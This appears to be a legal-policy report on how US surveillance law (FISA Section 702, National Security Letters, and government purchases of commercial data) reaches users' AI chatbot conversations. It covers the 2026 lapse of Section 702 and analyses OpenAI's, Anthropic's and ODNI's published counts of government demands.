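The original FISA procedure resembles a warrant application. With the Attorney General's approval, an official asks the FISA Court for an order against one target. The official must explain under oath why they believe that the target is a foreign power, such as a government or terrorist group, or an agent of one, and that the target uses or is about to use the account or line in question. The judge hears only the government's side and must find probable cause on both points. The judge need not find that the target probably committed a crime, though the definition of an agent nearly requires this when the target is a US person, mainly a citizen or lawful permanent resident.

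Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, does not require the court to approve each target. Intelligence analysts choose the targets, and the court reviews a set of general rules once a year.

| | Individual FISA order | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible targets | A foreign power or its agent, including Americans | Non-US persons whom the government reasonably believes to be abroad |
| What the judge examines | The case against one target | The rules for choosing targets, handling data and searching it |
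| Who chooses the account | The government proposes it and the judge approves it | An analyst |
| Time limit | Up to 90 days for a US person, then renewal | Up to a year for the whole programme |

The government argued for the change on the grounds that many of the world's communications companies are American. If a terrorism suspect in one foreign country emailed someone in another through an American service, the government needed a court order to get the messages from the company. According to the Congressional Research Service, the George W. Bush administration had first avoided the problem by collecting data outside FISA after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The press exposed that programme in 2005. In January 2007 the FISA Court let the government decide which targets had terrorist links, but in May the court resumed making that decision itself. The administration complained of an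 "intelligence gap", and Congress passed a temporary law, the Protect America Act, that August. Section 702 replaced it the following July.

The constitutional argument for Section 702 is that foreigners abroad have little or no Fourth Amendment protection. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. Most American reformers don't dispute that point but object to what the government does with the messages of Americans who were in touch with the targets.

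### How Section 702 collection works

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but its rules still govern the collection that continues under the court's last approval.

Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write certifications that set the scope and rules of collection. A certification covers a subject rather than a person. Three were in force in 2022, and the government has described their subjects as foreign governments and related bodies, terrorism, and weapons proliferation. Each comes with procedures for choosing targets, limiting what agencies keep and share about US persons, and searching the collected data.

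The FISA Court checks whether those procedures satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment. It can order corrections or approve the certification for up to a year, but it does not approve a list of targets.

The government can then send a directive, an instruction that obliges a company to help. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Opinion and Order* (2022) quotes one that required a company to "immediately provide the Government with all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection, and to protect the collection's secrecy. It also bound the company's affiliates, subsidiaries, officers and employees. It named no targets, because the government would identify those to the company "from time to time". A company that objects can ask the court to change or cancel a directive, and the government can ask the court to enforce one. A company that disobeys the court's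 order can be held in contempt.

Analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) choose most targets. They must reasonably believe that the person is a foreigner outside the United States and expect to obtain foreign intelligence. They may not target a foreigner as a pretext for spying on a particular American. When the subject is a foreigner, foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power or territory that merely relates to American national defence or foreign affairs. Since 2024 the definition has also included the international trade in drugs that cause overdose deaths. The Lyon engineer, who designs satellite parts, could therefore qualify as a target without being suspected of anything.

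After choosing a target, the analyst gives the company a selector, typically an email address or phone number that the target uses. A selector must belong to a particular person or account, so it can't be a keyword. In 2024 Congress also banned "abouts" collection, in which an agency gathers messages that mention a target but aren't to or from them. These limits rule out a Section 702 version of a reverse warrant. An agency couldn't ask a chatbot company who typed a certain phrase, or demand every conversation in which other users mention the engineer.

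In what the government calls downstream collection, a company searches its systems and sends the data to the agency. In upstream collection, telecommunications carriers help the agency collect messages as they cross the network. Upstream collection would yield little from a chatbot, because encryption in transit hides the prompts from the carrier. An agency would need help from the chatbot company, or perhaps from the firm hosting its servers.

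Incidental collection is the gathering of communications from people who were in contact with a target but were not targets. If the engineer emails a customer in Ohio, the agency gets the customer's replies too. A chatbot conversation has only one human participant, but it can include other people's messages, because users paste them into prompts and a chatbot with access to an inbox can copy them into its history. The engineer's chats could contain emails from Americans who have never used the service. An agency may keep and share such material if, for example, it needs the information to understand foreign intelligence or finds evidence of a crime in it.

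Agencies store what they collect and can search it later, including by an American's name or email address. The strictest rules apply to the FBI because it is also a police force. The Congressional Research Service lists the main ones, each with limited exceptions:

- FBI staff may not search for a US person solely to find evidence of a crime.
- A supervisor or lawyer must approve a search for a US person in advance.
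- The FBI's deputy director must approve searches for elected officials, candidates, political organisations and the media.

No judge has to approve these searches. Reformers call them backdoor searches because an agent can read an American's messages without the order the government would need to target that American directly.

### Which companies the government can serve

The government can send a directive only to an "electronic communication service provider". Until 2024, FISA's definition covered telecommunications carriers, electronic communication services, remote computing services and "any other communication service provider" with access to communications in transit or storage, as well as the officers, employees and agents of these companies. FISA takes its definitions of electronic communication service and remote computing service from the same 1986 legislation that created the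 Stored Communications Act (SCA), so some of the uncertainty about chatbots under the SCA also applies to FISA.

In 2022 an unnamed company challenged a directive as it applied to one of its services, while accepting that it was a covered provider for some of its business. Judge Rudolph Contreras of the FISA Court agreed that he should examine each service separately, since a firm that runs an email service does not automatically provide a communication service in everything else it does. He concluded that the disputed service did not give its users the ability to send or receive communications. He compared it to a mobile phone, which lets a person use a communication service but is not itself one.

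As a fallback, the government argued that the company was an "other communication service provider". Contreras interpreted that phrase in light of the categories listed before it and held that it covered only businesses offering similar services. The government said it needed the company's help to acquire "critical foreign intelligence", but he replied that if it wanted directives to reach further, "its recourse is with Congress". He removed the disputed service from the directive and left the rest in force.

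The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals from the FISA Court, upheld the decision in 2023. It too left any gap in the law for Congress to fix. The government blacked out the company's name and business in both opinions when it published them that year. *The New York Times* later reported that the dispute concerned a data centre for cloud computing.

Congress changed the definition in April 2024 with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA). The act added any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications, but exempted hotels and similar public accommodation, homes, community facilities and restaurants. Critics pointed out that the new wording could still cover an office landlord or a contractor who maintains a company's routers. The Justice Department promised senators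 that it would use the change only for the type of provider in the court case, but a later administration could drop that promise. A bill now before Congress, S. 3893, would narrow the definition again.

#### Whether a chatbot company qualifies

No public ruling has decided whether the government can serve a directive on a chatbot company for its chatbot, but the government has several good arguments under the statute that it can. No chatbot company has publicly acknowledged receiving such a directive.

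A chatbot company probably fits most easily into the category of remote computing service, since it stores conversations and processes what users type. A company that trains its models on chats may fall outside the SCA's rules for these services, but the condition that would exclude it is in section 2703, and FISA uses only the SCA's definition of the term. A company's training policy should therefore not affect whether it can receive a directive.

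The chatbot itself fits less easily within the term "electronic communication service." Contreras read that term as most naturally covering networks, email and messaging, where the provider carries messages for its users. Under his service-by-service approach, a group chat feature might qualify even if an ordinary conversation between one user and the chatbot does not.

He also gave the example of a firm that sells storage or processing only to selected clients, rather than to the public. Such a firm would fall outside the remote computing category, but he thought "other communication service provider" would probably cover it. A company that offers a chatbot only to corporate clients might resemble that firm.

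The 2024 wording makes these distinctions less important, because if prompts count as communications, a chatbot company plainly has access to equipment that stores electronic communications. The same wording could also cover the data centre that houses the servers, as Congress seems to have intended. A chatbot company's best remaining argument would be that a prompt to a machine is not a communication. Judge Corley's finding that OpenAI had not shown that the SCA applies to ChatGPT doesn't bind the FISA Court, but a company resisting a directive could cite it. If OpenAI did so, it would be contradicting its own argument to Corley.

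### The repeal of June 2026

Congress has set an expiry date each time it has renewed Section 702. RISAA set the date at 20 April 2026, and Congress later moved it to 12 June. On 5 June a procedural vote on an extension failed in the Senate, where seven Republicans joined the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The House rejected an extension on 11 June. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) links the collapse in Democratic support to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily.

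Collection continued after the repeal because the 2008 law that created Section 702 has a transition clause, which keeps any "order, authorization, or directive" in effect until it expires. According to the Brennan Center, a legal-policy institute that favours reform, the FISA Court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, so they should run until 17 March 2027. The court's order is classified, so the public knows of the approval mainly from lawmakers and their aides. In the spring, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish the order within 15 days. It still had not done so by 4 December, according to a summary from that date, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

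Supporters of renewal warned that companies might stop cooperating. A White House official said telecommunications companies could refuse new requests because they would lose their legal immunity without the statute (Washington Times, 2026). Customers could then sue them for unlawfully disclosing messages. Some providers had begun to refuse requests before the law nearly lapsed in 2024.

The text of the transition clause contradicts what the official said about immunity. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) notes that the liability protections "shall continue to apply to any directive" and that the FISA Court can still compel a company to comply. When the Protect America Act expired in February 2008, Yahoo was resisting directives issued under it, and the FISA Court held that it could still enforce them. The two transition clauses are worded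 so similarly that a company would struggle to argue for a different result now.

Defense One (2026) reported uncertainty in June about whether agencies could add new targets under certifications the court had already approved. The wording of the 2022 directive favours the government, since it obliged the company to act on selectors the government would supply later. If current directives are worded the same way, adding the engineer's email address in December 2026 would only be using an existing instruction.

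A company that had no directive on 12 June is in a stronger position. The clause preserves existing directives, and a lawyer could argue that the power to issue new ones ended with the statute. The government could answer that the clause also preserves the court's authorisation, which is carried out by issuing directives. No published decision resolves this. The question could matter a good deal to chatbot companies, which are young and may not have received directives before the repeal.

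Once the certifications expire, the government can't start or continue collection under Section 702 unless Congress acts. It would generally need an individual order for each target. FISA has a narrow exception that lets the president approve surveillance without a court order for up to a year, but it covers such things as communication lines used exclusively by foreign powers, not consumer chatbots. In June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted if necessary. But as the White House official told The Washington Times, an executive order can't compel private companies to hand over data.

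### Renewal and the proposed warrant rule

In July, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that Congress was showing little urgency. Democrats then won both chambers in November, which changed the incentives because reformers expect to have more influence from January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Republican Senator Mike Rounds wants to attach a renewal of Section 702 to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act before January, and told *The Hill* that otherwise "it's going to be a very different 702".

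Demand Progress, an advocacy group, and 26 other organisations wrote to congressional leaders on 12 November to oppose that plan, partly because members would have little chance to debate a surveillance law inside a huge defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has sought changes for years, also opposes a renewal this year without major reforms. In their joint letter, the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law and warned that delay would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad. As of early December, it was still unclear whether the defence bill would include Section 702.

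The main dispute is whether agents should need a warrant before they search the stored data for information about an American. H.R. 8035 would extend the law unchanged, while S. 3893 would add a warrant requirement.

The government argues that it collected the data lawfully, so looking through it is not a new search. The FISA Court found the programme reasonable as a whole and on that basis approved search procedures that don't require a warrant. Officials also argue that a warrant would come too late to help. For example, an FBI agent may want to search for an American company's name because foreign hackers seem to be attacking it, but at that stage the agent has no probable cause to believe that the company has done anything wrong.

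Reformers answer that the government could collect the data without a warrant only because its target was a foreigner abroad, and that an agent who searches the data for an American's name is interested in someone the Fourth Amendment protects. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which includes New York, accepted that the collection was lawful but held that a later search of the data might have to be judged separately under the Fourth Amendment. Back in the trial court, Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall ruled that the FBI had needed a warrant for its searches about Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident convicted of trying to support terrorists. She still allowed the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

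The FBI example is the government's best argument, but it mostly concerns victims, and Congress could exempt searches from a warrant rule when a victim consents or when they respond to an emergency. It is harder to justify reading an American suspect's messages on less evidence than a detective would need to get them from the email provider. A warrant rule would not help the engineer, though. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* infers that agencies could still search for foreigners' data without a warrant.

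### National Security Letters

The FBI can also demand certain records with a National Security Letter (NSL), which a senior FBI official can sign without a judge's approval. Section 2709 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code covers letters to communication companies. The official must certify that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation into international terrorism or foreign spying. If the investigation concerns a US person, it can't rest solely on activity that the First Amendment protects, such as a speech. Since 2015 the letter has had to name a specific person, account or similar identifier, so the FBI can't use it to collect records in bulk.

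The FBI can use a national security letter (NSL) to obtain only non-content data. Section 2709 lets it request a customer's name, address, length of service and "toll billing records", which for a phone line means a list of calls. The section does not mention prompts or messages. It is less clear about online records. One subsection requires companies to hand over "electronic communication transactional records", but the subsection on what the FBI may request omits that phrase. In 2008 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the FBI may request only the items listed in that subsection. The FBI has since asked Congress to add online records to the list, and a Senate proposal to do so narrowly failed in 2016.

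Under the shorter list, the FBI could learn who owns a chatbot account and how long they have had it. On a broader reading, it might also get login times and IP addresses, which could show where the user was.

#### The gag and judicial review

The FBI can forbid a company to reveal a national security letter (NSL) by certifying that disclosure might endanger national security or someone's life, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The company may still consult a lawyer and tell employees whose help it needs to comply.

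A company that receives a national security letter can ask a federal court to cancel it as unreasonable, oppressive or unlawful. To challenge any gag order attached to it, the company need only notify the government, which then has 30 days to ask a judge to uphold the secrecy. Congress enacted that procedure in 2015, after the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit found the older gag rules unconstitutional. The FBI must review each gag order after three years and again when the investigation closes. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit appeals court, which covers California, upheld the revised system against a First Amendment challenge by the phone company CREDO Mobile and the internet company Cloudflare.

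These procedures protect the company that receives the letter more than the user. The company can go to court, but it may have no business reason to spend money contesting a request for one customer's name, and a user who never learns of the letter can't contest it.

#### Whether a chatbot company can receive one

Section 2709 applies to a "wire or electronic communication service provider" and does not mention remote computing services, the category that chatbots fit most easily. This weakens the FBI's case for applying the section to a chatbot company. The FBI would have to argue that the company gives users the ability to send or receive communications. It could cite the web-browsing cases that Pfefferkorn relies on, in which courts treated a person's exchange with a website as an electronic communication. But the FISA Court's 2022 opinion takes a narrow view of who provides the communication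 service in such an exchange.

RISAA changed only FISA's definition, so it doesn't help the FBI with NSLs. As a result, a chatbot company may properly receive a Section 702 directive for someone's conversations, yet have a decent objection to an NSL that asks only for the person's name. Raising that objection in a criminal matter would gain the company little, because prosecutors can get the same name with a grand jury subpoena.

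### Buying data instead of demanding it

Government agencies can avoid all of these procedures by buying data that is already for sale. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter v. United States*, the 2018 decision on cell-tower records, as requiring a warrant to buy commercial data for intelligence purposes. In a letter that Wyden published in January 2024, the NSA confirmed that it buys some Americans' internet connection records. These records don't contain prompts, but they can show when a particular IP address contacted a chatbot's servers.

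The government defends these purchases on two grounds. First, FISA and the SCA regulate how it compels or intercepts data, and a broker who sells a database does so voluntarily. Second, the Fourth Amendment generally allows officials to do what any member of the public could do. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the Supreme Court let police look into a fenced yard from an aeroplane because anyone flying over could have seen the same thing. The government argues that an intelligence agency can likewise buy a location database if an advertising firm can.

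Reformers reply that this makes the warrant rule depend on whether a company prefers to sell its data or wait for an order. The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The groups that oppose renewal through the defence bill want any Section 702 deal to include a ban on buying Americans' data. In Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), Jason Pye of the Due Process Institute calls it "incomprehensible" that Congress might renew Section 702 without such a ban.

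*Chatrie v. United States* weakens one basis for the government's argument. Agencies had relied on the third-party doctrine, but that doctrine no longer removes Fourth Amendment protection from phone location data, the kind that brokers most often sell. Justice Kagan's reasoning about opt-ins also matters because brokers usually get location data from apps whose users tapped a permission button.

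*Chatrie* involved a warrant served on an unwilling company, so a court could limit the ruling to data that the government compels a company to hand over. Justice Neil Gorsuch's property theory might apply better to data that the government buys. If a location log belongs to the user, the app company has no more right to sell it than a valet has to sell a customer's car. The government would point to the app's terms, which may permit the sale. A judge would have to decide whether a clause that hardly anyone reads amounts to real consent. *Chatrie* suggests some scepticism about that but does not settle the question.

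Even a favourable ruling might be hard to enforce. A defendant can ask a court to exclude evidence, but an intelligence agency that buys a database may never bring a prosecution, and the people whose data it contains won't know about the purchase.

Chat contents should be harder to buy than location data, because the Stored Communications Act's ban on voluntarily disclosing them also rules out sales to brokers. If the act doesn't cover chatbots, the remaining limits come mostly from the company's own promises and general consumer-protection law. Brokers can also get chats through third-party software. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that popular browser extensions, including one marketed as a privacy tool, had copied users' chats with ChatGPT, Claude and other services and passed them to a data broker. Nothing public indicates that an intelligence agency bought those chats.

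### The Lyon engineer in December 2026

The engineer's position depends first on whether the chatbot company already had a Section 702 directive on 12 June, which neither the engineer nor the public can check. If it did, an NSA analyst can probably add the engineer's email address and receive the stored chats, including uploaded drawings, until 17 March 2027. The analyst would need to document a foreign intelligence purpose. Information about satellite parts could meet that requirement if the parts have military uses or if the French government is a customer.

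An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022 barred intelligence agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies an advantage, but it allowed them to collect such information to protect national security. The two purposes are easy to confuse when the information concerns satellite technology.

The company's Irish subsidiary would offer limited protection because the 2022 directive expressly covered subsidiaries. European data-protection law generally doesn't recognise a foreign government's demand unless an international agreement supports it, so the company could be legally required both to hand over the chats and to withhold them.

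If the company had no directive, the agency could send one now and risk a challenge over its power to do so. It could also apply for an individual FISA order, but on the known facts the engineer is neither a foreign power nor an agent of one. The government might have a case if the French state directs and controls the employer, which could make the employer a foreign power. It would then need to show probable cause that the employer uses, or is about to use, the engineer's account. That would be harder to show for an employee's private chatbot subscription than for a company account full of design files.

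An NSL would not work either, because nobody suspects the engineer of terrorism or spying, and interest in a French manufacturer does not count as investigating either. The agency could buy location or advertising data about the engineer's phone, and *Chatrie* would do little to protect a French citizen in France. The agency could also collect data outside the United States, for instance by hacking the phone in Lyon. FISA does not govern that kind of operation against a foreigner, and the agency would not need the chatbot company's cooperation.

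If the engineer flew to Houston for a trade fair, the agency would have to stop Section 702 collection during the visit, unless a short emergency exception applied, because the law allows it to target only people it reasonably believes to be abroad.

The engineer has one formal remedy. Biden's order let Europeans complain through their national data regulator, which in France is the CNIL, and then appeal to a special review court in the United States. Complainants do not have to prove that surveillance took place, but they all get the same answer, that the reviewers either found no violation or ordered a suitable remedy, without learning which.

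## What the published counts of demands show

Published counts give some idea of how often agencies use these powers. Several technology companies publish counts of the demands they receive from police, usually every six months. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, publishes surveillance statistics once a year. The companies' counts show that police demands for chats are growing quickly from a very low base, but their figures on national-security demands are much vaguer.

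### Police demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI counts requests for content, requests for non-content data and emergency requests separately.

| Period | Content requests | Led to disclosure | Non-content requests | Led to disclosure | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–June 2024 | 8 | 6 | 29 | 18 | 0 |
| July–Dec 2024 | 13 | 10 | 57 | 43 | 1 |
| July–Dec 2025 | 75 | 62 | 224 | 146 | 10 |
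| Jan–June 2026 | 146 | Not given | 620 | Not given | 28 |

OpenAI received 8 requests for content in the first half of 2024 and 146 in the first half of 2026, about 18 times as many. Non-content requests grew about 21-fold over the same period. Content requests rose from 13 in the second half of 2024 to 75 in the second half of 2025, but the table omits the six months in between. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, content requests nearly doubled and non-content requests nearly tripled.

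Some of this growth probably reflects ChatGPT's growing popularity. OpenAI doesn't publish user numbers alongside these counts, so they can't show whether police have become more likely to ask about any given user. The mix of demands has changed little. Excluding emergency requests, content requests made up 19% to 25% of the total in every period.

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of content requests and 65% of non-content requests. Content requests may succeed more often because a judge has usually approved them in advance. A year earlier, it disclosed data for about three-quarters of each kind, but it received so few content requests that one more failure would have lowered that rate by eight points.

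These percentages are a poor measure of how often OpenAI resists. A request can fail because the company refused it, the agency withdrew it or no account matched, and OpenAI does not separate these outcomes. A request that produced only part of what police wanted still counts as a disclosure.

Anthropic received no government requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received 2 content requests covering 8 accounts and provided data for both. It received 20 non-content requests covering 55 accounts and provided data for 7. It also received 7 preservation requests covering 29 accounts, more than three times as many as the content requests covered. OpenAI publishes no figure for preservation requests, so police may have had many more ChatGPT histories copied than its content requests covered.

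Both AI companies still receive few demands compared with an older technology company. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* counts 27,412 law-enforcement requests for consumer data in the second half of 2025, about 90 times OpenAI's total for the same months. Microsoft rejected 20.6% of the requests and found no data for another 13%. It disclosed non-content data in 61% of cases and content in only about 5%, while OpenAI disclosed content in about 20%. Investigators who contact a chatbot company may be more interested in what a user wrote, while those who contact Microsoft may often just want to know who owns an email address.

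American agencies sent 5,587 of the requests Microsoft received, or about a fifth. OpenAI and Anthropic do not break their totals down by country, so readers can't tell from their figures how much of the growth comes from American police.

#### Data that companies volunteer

The demand counts exclude reports that companies make about users to the authorities, whether voluntarily or because the law requires it. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearing house that passes reports of child sexual abuse to police. That is about 160 for every government request OpenAI received. Federal law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material when they find it.

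OpenAI also made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no earlier figure. The three-month total is larger than the number of content requests OpenAI received in the previous six months, so for some kinds of case the company may contact police more often than police contact it.

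Some of the rise in demands could also come from OpenAI's own reports, because an officer who receives one usually needs a subpoena or warrant to get anything more from the company. The published totals don't show whether this happened because they don't include the reason for each demand.

### Ranges for national-security demands

OpenAI and Anthropic leave FISA demands and National Security Letters (NSLs) out of these totals. Until 2014 companies could not report such demands at all. Microsoft and others sued, the government agreed to let them publish approximate figures, and Congress wrote the arrangement into law in 2015. Companies under a gag order can now choose from four reporting formats under 50 U.S.C. § 1874, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Public Reporting by Persons Subject to Orders*.

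| Lowest range | Frequency | NSLs and FISA demands | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–999 | Every six months | Separate | – |
| 0–499 | Every six months | Separate | Microsoft |
| 0–249 | Every six months | Combined | OpenAI |
| 0–99 | Every year | Combined | Anthropic |

A company that wants to report narrower ranges has to give less detail or publish later. OpenAI reported 0–249 national-security demands for the second half of 2025, affecting 0–249 accounts. It would have published the same figures whether it had received no demands, one national security letter asking for a name, or 200 demands for complete chat histories. Anthropic reported 0–99 demands for 2024, affecting 0–99 accounts, but it publishes these ranges only after a one-year delay. Anthropic's range for 2026, which will cover the months after Congress let Section 702 lapse, will therefore not appear until about the start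 of 2028.

Section 1874 adds a longer delay for new products under the two more detailed formats. A company that receives its first FISA order or directive for a service must wait 540 days before including it. An email provider that launched a chatbot and then received a directive for it could publish accurate ranges that omit the directive for a year and a half.

The ranges set an upper limit, and the account figures are more useful than the number of demands because one directive can cover many people. Microsoft reported 0–499 FISA orders for content in the first half of 2025, but those orders affected between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts. Based on OpenAI's account range, any FISA demands it received in late 2025 affected at most 249 accounts.

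A company that has never received a national-security demand has no gag order to obey, so it can publish that fact. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, lists "None" on its *National Security* page for every half-year from July 2019 to June 2025. A company that publishes a range has not necessarily received a demand, because it can use a range routinely to avoid revealing its first demand by no longer reporting "none".

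The government can also agree to let a company publish more. Section 1874, reproduced in FindLaw's *Public reporting by persons subject to orders*, lets the two sides agree on another "time, form, or manner" of reporting. Twitter's experience suggests that the government won't always consent.

#### Twitter's lawsuit

In 2014 Twitter drafted a transparency report on the national-security demands it had received between July and December 2013. It sent the draft to the FBI, which decided the numbers were classified and allowed Twitter to publish only a redacted version. Twitter sued, arguing that the First Amendment protected its right to publish the numbers.

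Twitter lost in the Ninth Circuit in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023). Judge Daniel Bress accepted that the restriction affected speech the First Amendment protects, but found it narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in national security. The government had argued that exact figures could help foreign adversaries learn which services American agencies watched. EFF called the decision "a new low in judicial deference" and objected that the court had let the Justice Department censor a company that never chose to join an investigation.

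The government's argument is strongest for a small service, where a change from no demands to three could alert the few people likely to be targets. It is weaker for totals that are years old. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024, when the numbers Twitter wanted to publish were ten years old. The ruling leaves OpenAI and Anthropic little chance of winning permission in court to publish exact counts.

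### Official surveillance statistics for 2025

The government publishes much more exact figures on its own surveillance. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) gives national totals for targets, orders and searches, but doesn't break them down by company or type of service.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 targets (estimate) | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
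| FBI search terms for US persons in Section 702 data | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Terms for US persons at three other agencies, for searching contents | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| Individual FISA orders | 352 | 342 | 278 |
| Targets of those orders (estimate) | 759 | 602 | 606 |
| NSLs | 11,158 | 10,854 | 8,865 |
| Requests within those NSLs | 32,946 | 37,267 | 29,203 |

#### Section 702 targets

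The number of Section 702 targets rose by 20% in 2025. It has risen every year since ODNI began publishing it, except in 2020, during the pandemic. In April 2025 the FISA Court approved a new certification covering the international drug trade, which gave agencies another basis for choosing targets, but ODNI does not say what caused the increase.

ODNI counts each email address or phone number as a separate target until an agency learns that one person uses several, so its count of targets may overstate the number of people targeted. The count excludes people in contact with a target, and ODNI publishes no estimate of how many Americans' messages the agencies collected through such contact.

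#### Searches for Americans

The FBI searched Section 702 data for US persons 119,383 times in 2022, and by 2025 the annual number had fallen 94%, according to *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet. ODNI attributes the low recent numbers mainly to tighter controls and staff caution about the rules Congress passed in April 2024. That explains only part of the fall, because searches had already halved in 2023.

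ODNI describes the 2025 increase as slight, but it was 34%. The FBI says it made at least 786 of the 2025 searches mainly to protect the person concerned, such as the victim of a foreign hack, and at least 3,934 concerned a target or subject of an FBI investigation. Supporters of a warrant rule can cite the second figure because those searches are closer to ordinary detective work than to warning a victim.

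The way the FBI counts searches complicates any comparison. It counts each search term once, however many times its staff use it, and one American may account for ten terms. If staff run 50 searches as a batch and only one concerns a US person, the FBI counts all 50. Its searches also cover only a small part of the Section 702 collection, because it receives data on only about 3% of targets.

In 2025 the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together recorded slightly more US-person search terms than the FBI, although the political argument mostly concerns the FBI. The three agencies' total includes terms that NSA lawyers approved but analysts may never have used. The counts also do not show whether staff followed the rules. EPIC, a privacy group, is suing to obtain a FISA Court opinion that it says describes "major compliance problems" with Section 702.

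#### Individual orders and NSLs

Individual FISA orders fell by 19% in 2025, but the number of targets barely changed because one order can cover several people. Only 49 of the 606 targets were US persons. The government had more than 500 Section 702 targets for every target of an individual order.

The FBI issued 18% fewer national security letters (NSLs) in 2025 than in 2024, and the number of requests in them fell 22%. A single letter naming three email addresses counts as one NSL and three requests. The counts include letters to banks and credit agencies, so they do not show how many letters the FBI sent to communication companies or to chatbot companies.

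*An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (2024) found the older NSL figures hard to check because the official statistics changed format repeatedly, appeared as scanned documents and contradicted one another. Small errors still occur. The previous edition of ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* recorded 5,412 identifiers collected under business-records orders in 2023, and the 2026 edition has 5,421. Discrepancies this small don't affect the trends, but they are a reason not to read much into changes of a few items.

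Very little of this surveillance is disclosed in court. In 2025 American prosecutors told defendants in six criminal proceedings that they intended to use information from FISA surveillance or searches. None of the notices given from 2023 to 2025 involved Section 702.

### What the counts leave out

A count of demands does not measure how much data each one produced. In 2025 the FISA Court issued three business-records orders, each with one target, and the government collected 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers under them. In 2024, eight orders produced 63,260. ODNI publishes the number of both orders and identifiers, but chatbot companies publish nothing comparable. The 62 successful requests to OpenAI for content in late 2025 covered 84 accounts, but the company's figures don't show whether police received two messages from each account or three years of conversations.

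Reverse warrants make this problem worse. Suppose a warrant requires the chatbot company to search every user's conversations for the phrase in the web-forum screenshot, and the company finds one match. The company would count one content request and one account, as it would for a warrant naming the Ohio suspect. Abdalla reports that the Global Network Initiative is preparing a study of how governments and others use legal process to get data from generative AI services, which may show how common such demands are.

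The Ohio case could also inflate the count. Detectives who send a preservation request, a subpoena and then a warrant for the same account make three demands about one person. Anthropic's report would include all three, and OpenAI's would include two.

Sealing and gag orders usually hide the details of a case, but the company still counts the demand in its total. Microsoft, for instance, says its published ranges reflect every national-security order that it received or that was active in the reporting period. OpenAI and Anthropic publish how many demands they received but not how many came with a gag order, so outsiders cannot estimate how many users were never told about a request for their chats.

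Some demands go to organisations that publish no counts. Anthropic encourages agencies to ask its customers for data directly, and Microsoft does the same for its business customers. If the Lyon engineer used a chatbot through an employer's account, French police might get the conversations from the employer. The chatbot company might then record a request that led to no disclosure, or no request at all if the police went to the employer first.

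Purchases of user data don't appear in the company totals or in ODNI's report, which covers only FISA, NSLs and requests to reveal Americans' names in intelligence reports.

The published counts also leave out data that police take from seized phones. If the Ohio detectives had read the saved chats on the suspect's phone instead of serving a warrant on the company, the company's count of content requests would be one lower, even though the police would have read the same conversations.

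## What court records show about demands for AI chats

Court records supply some of the detail that published totals lack, and in a small number of cases they show how American investigators got someone's chatbot conversations. In some cases the company supplied the chats, and in others police read them on a phone or computer that they had seized or that the owner let them search.

### Chats that a company supplied

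#### The Homeland Security warrant to OpenAI

Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a federal agency, had been looking since 2019 for a person suspected of running or moderating at least 15 dark-web forums that carried child sexual abuse material, according to heise online's *Precedent*. Its agents had only a username. During an undercover online conversation, the suspect mentioned using ChatGPT and quoted two prompts along with some of the replies. Neither prompt concerned the crime. In one, the suspect had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. (The undercover agent worked for HSI, not the FBI, as Abdalla's summary has it.)

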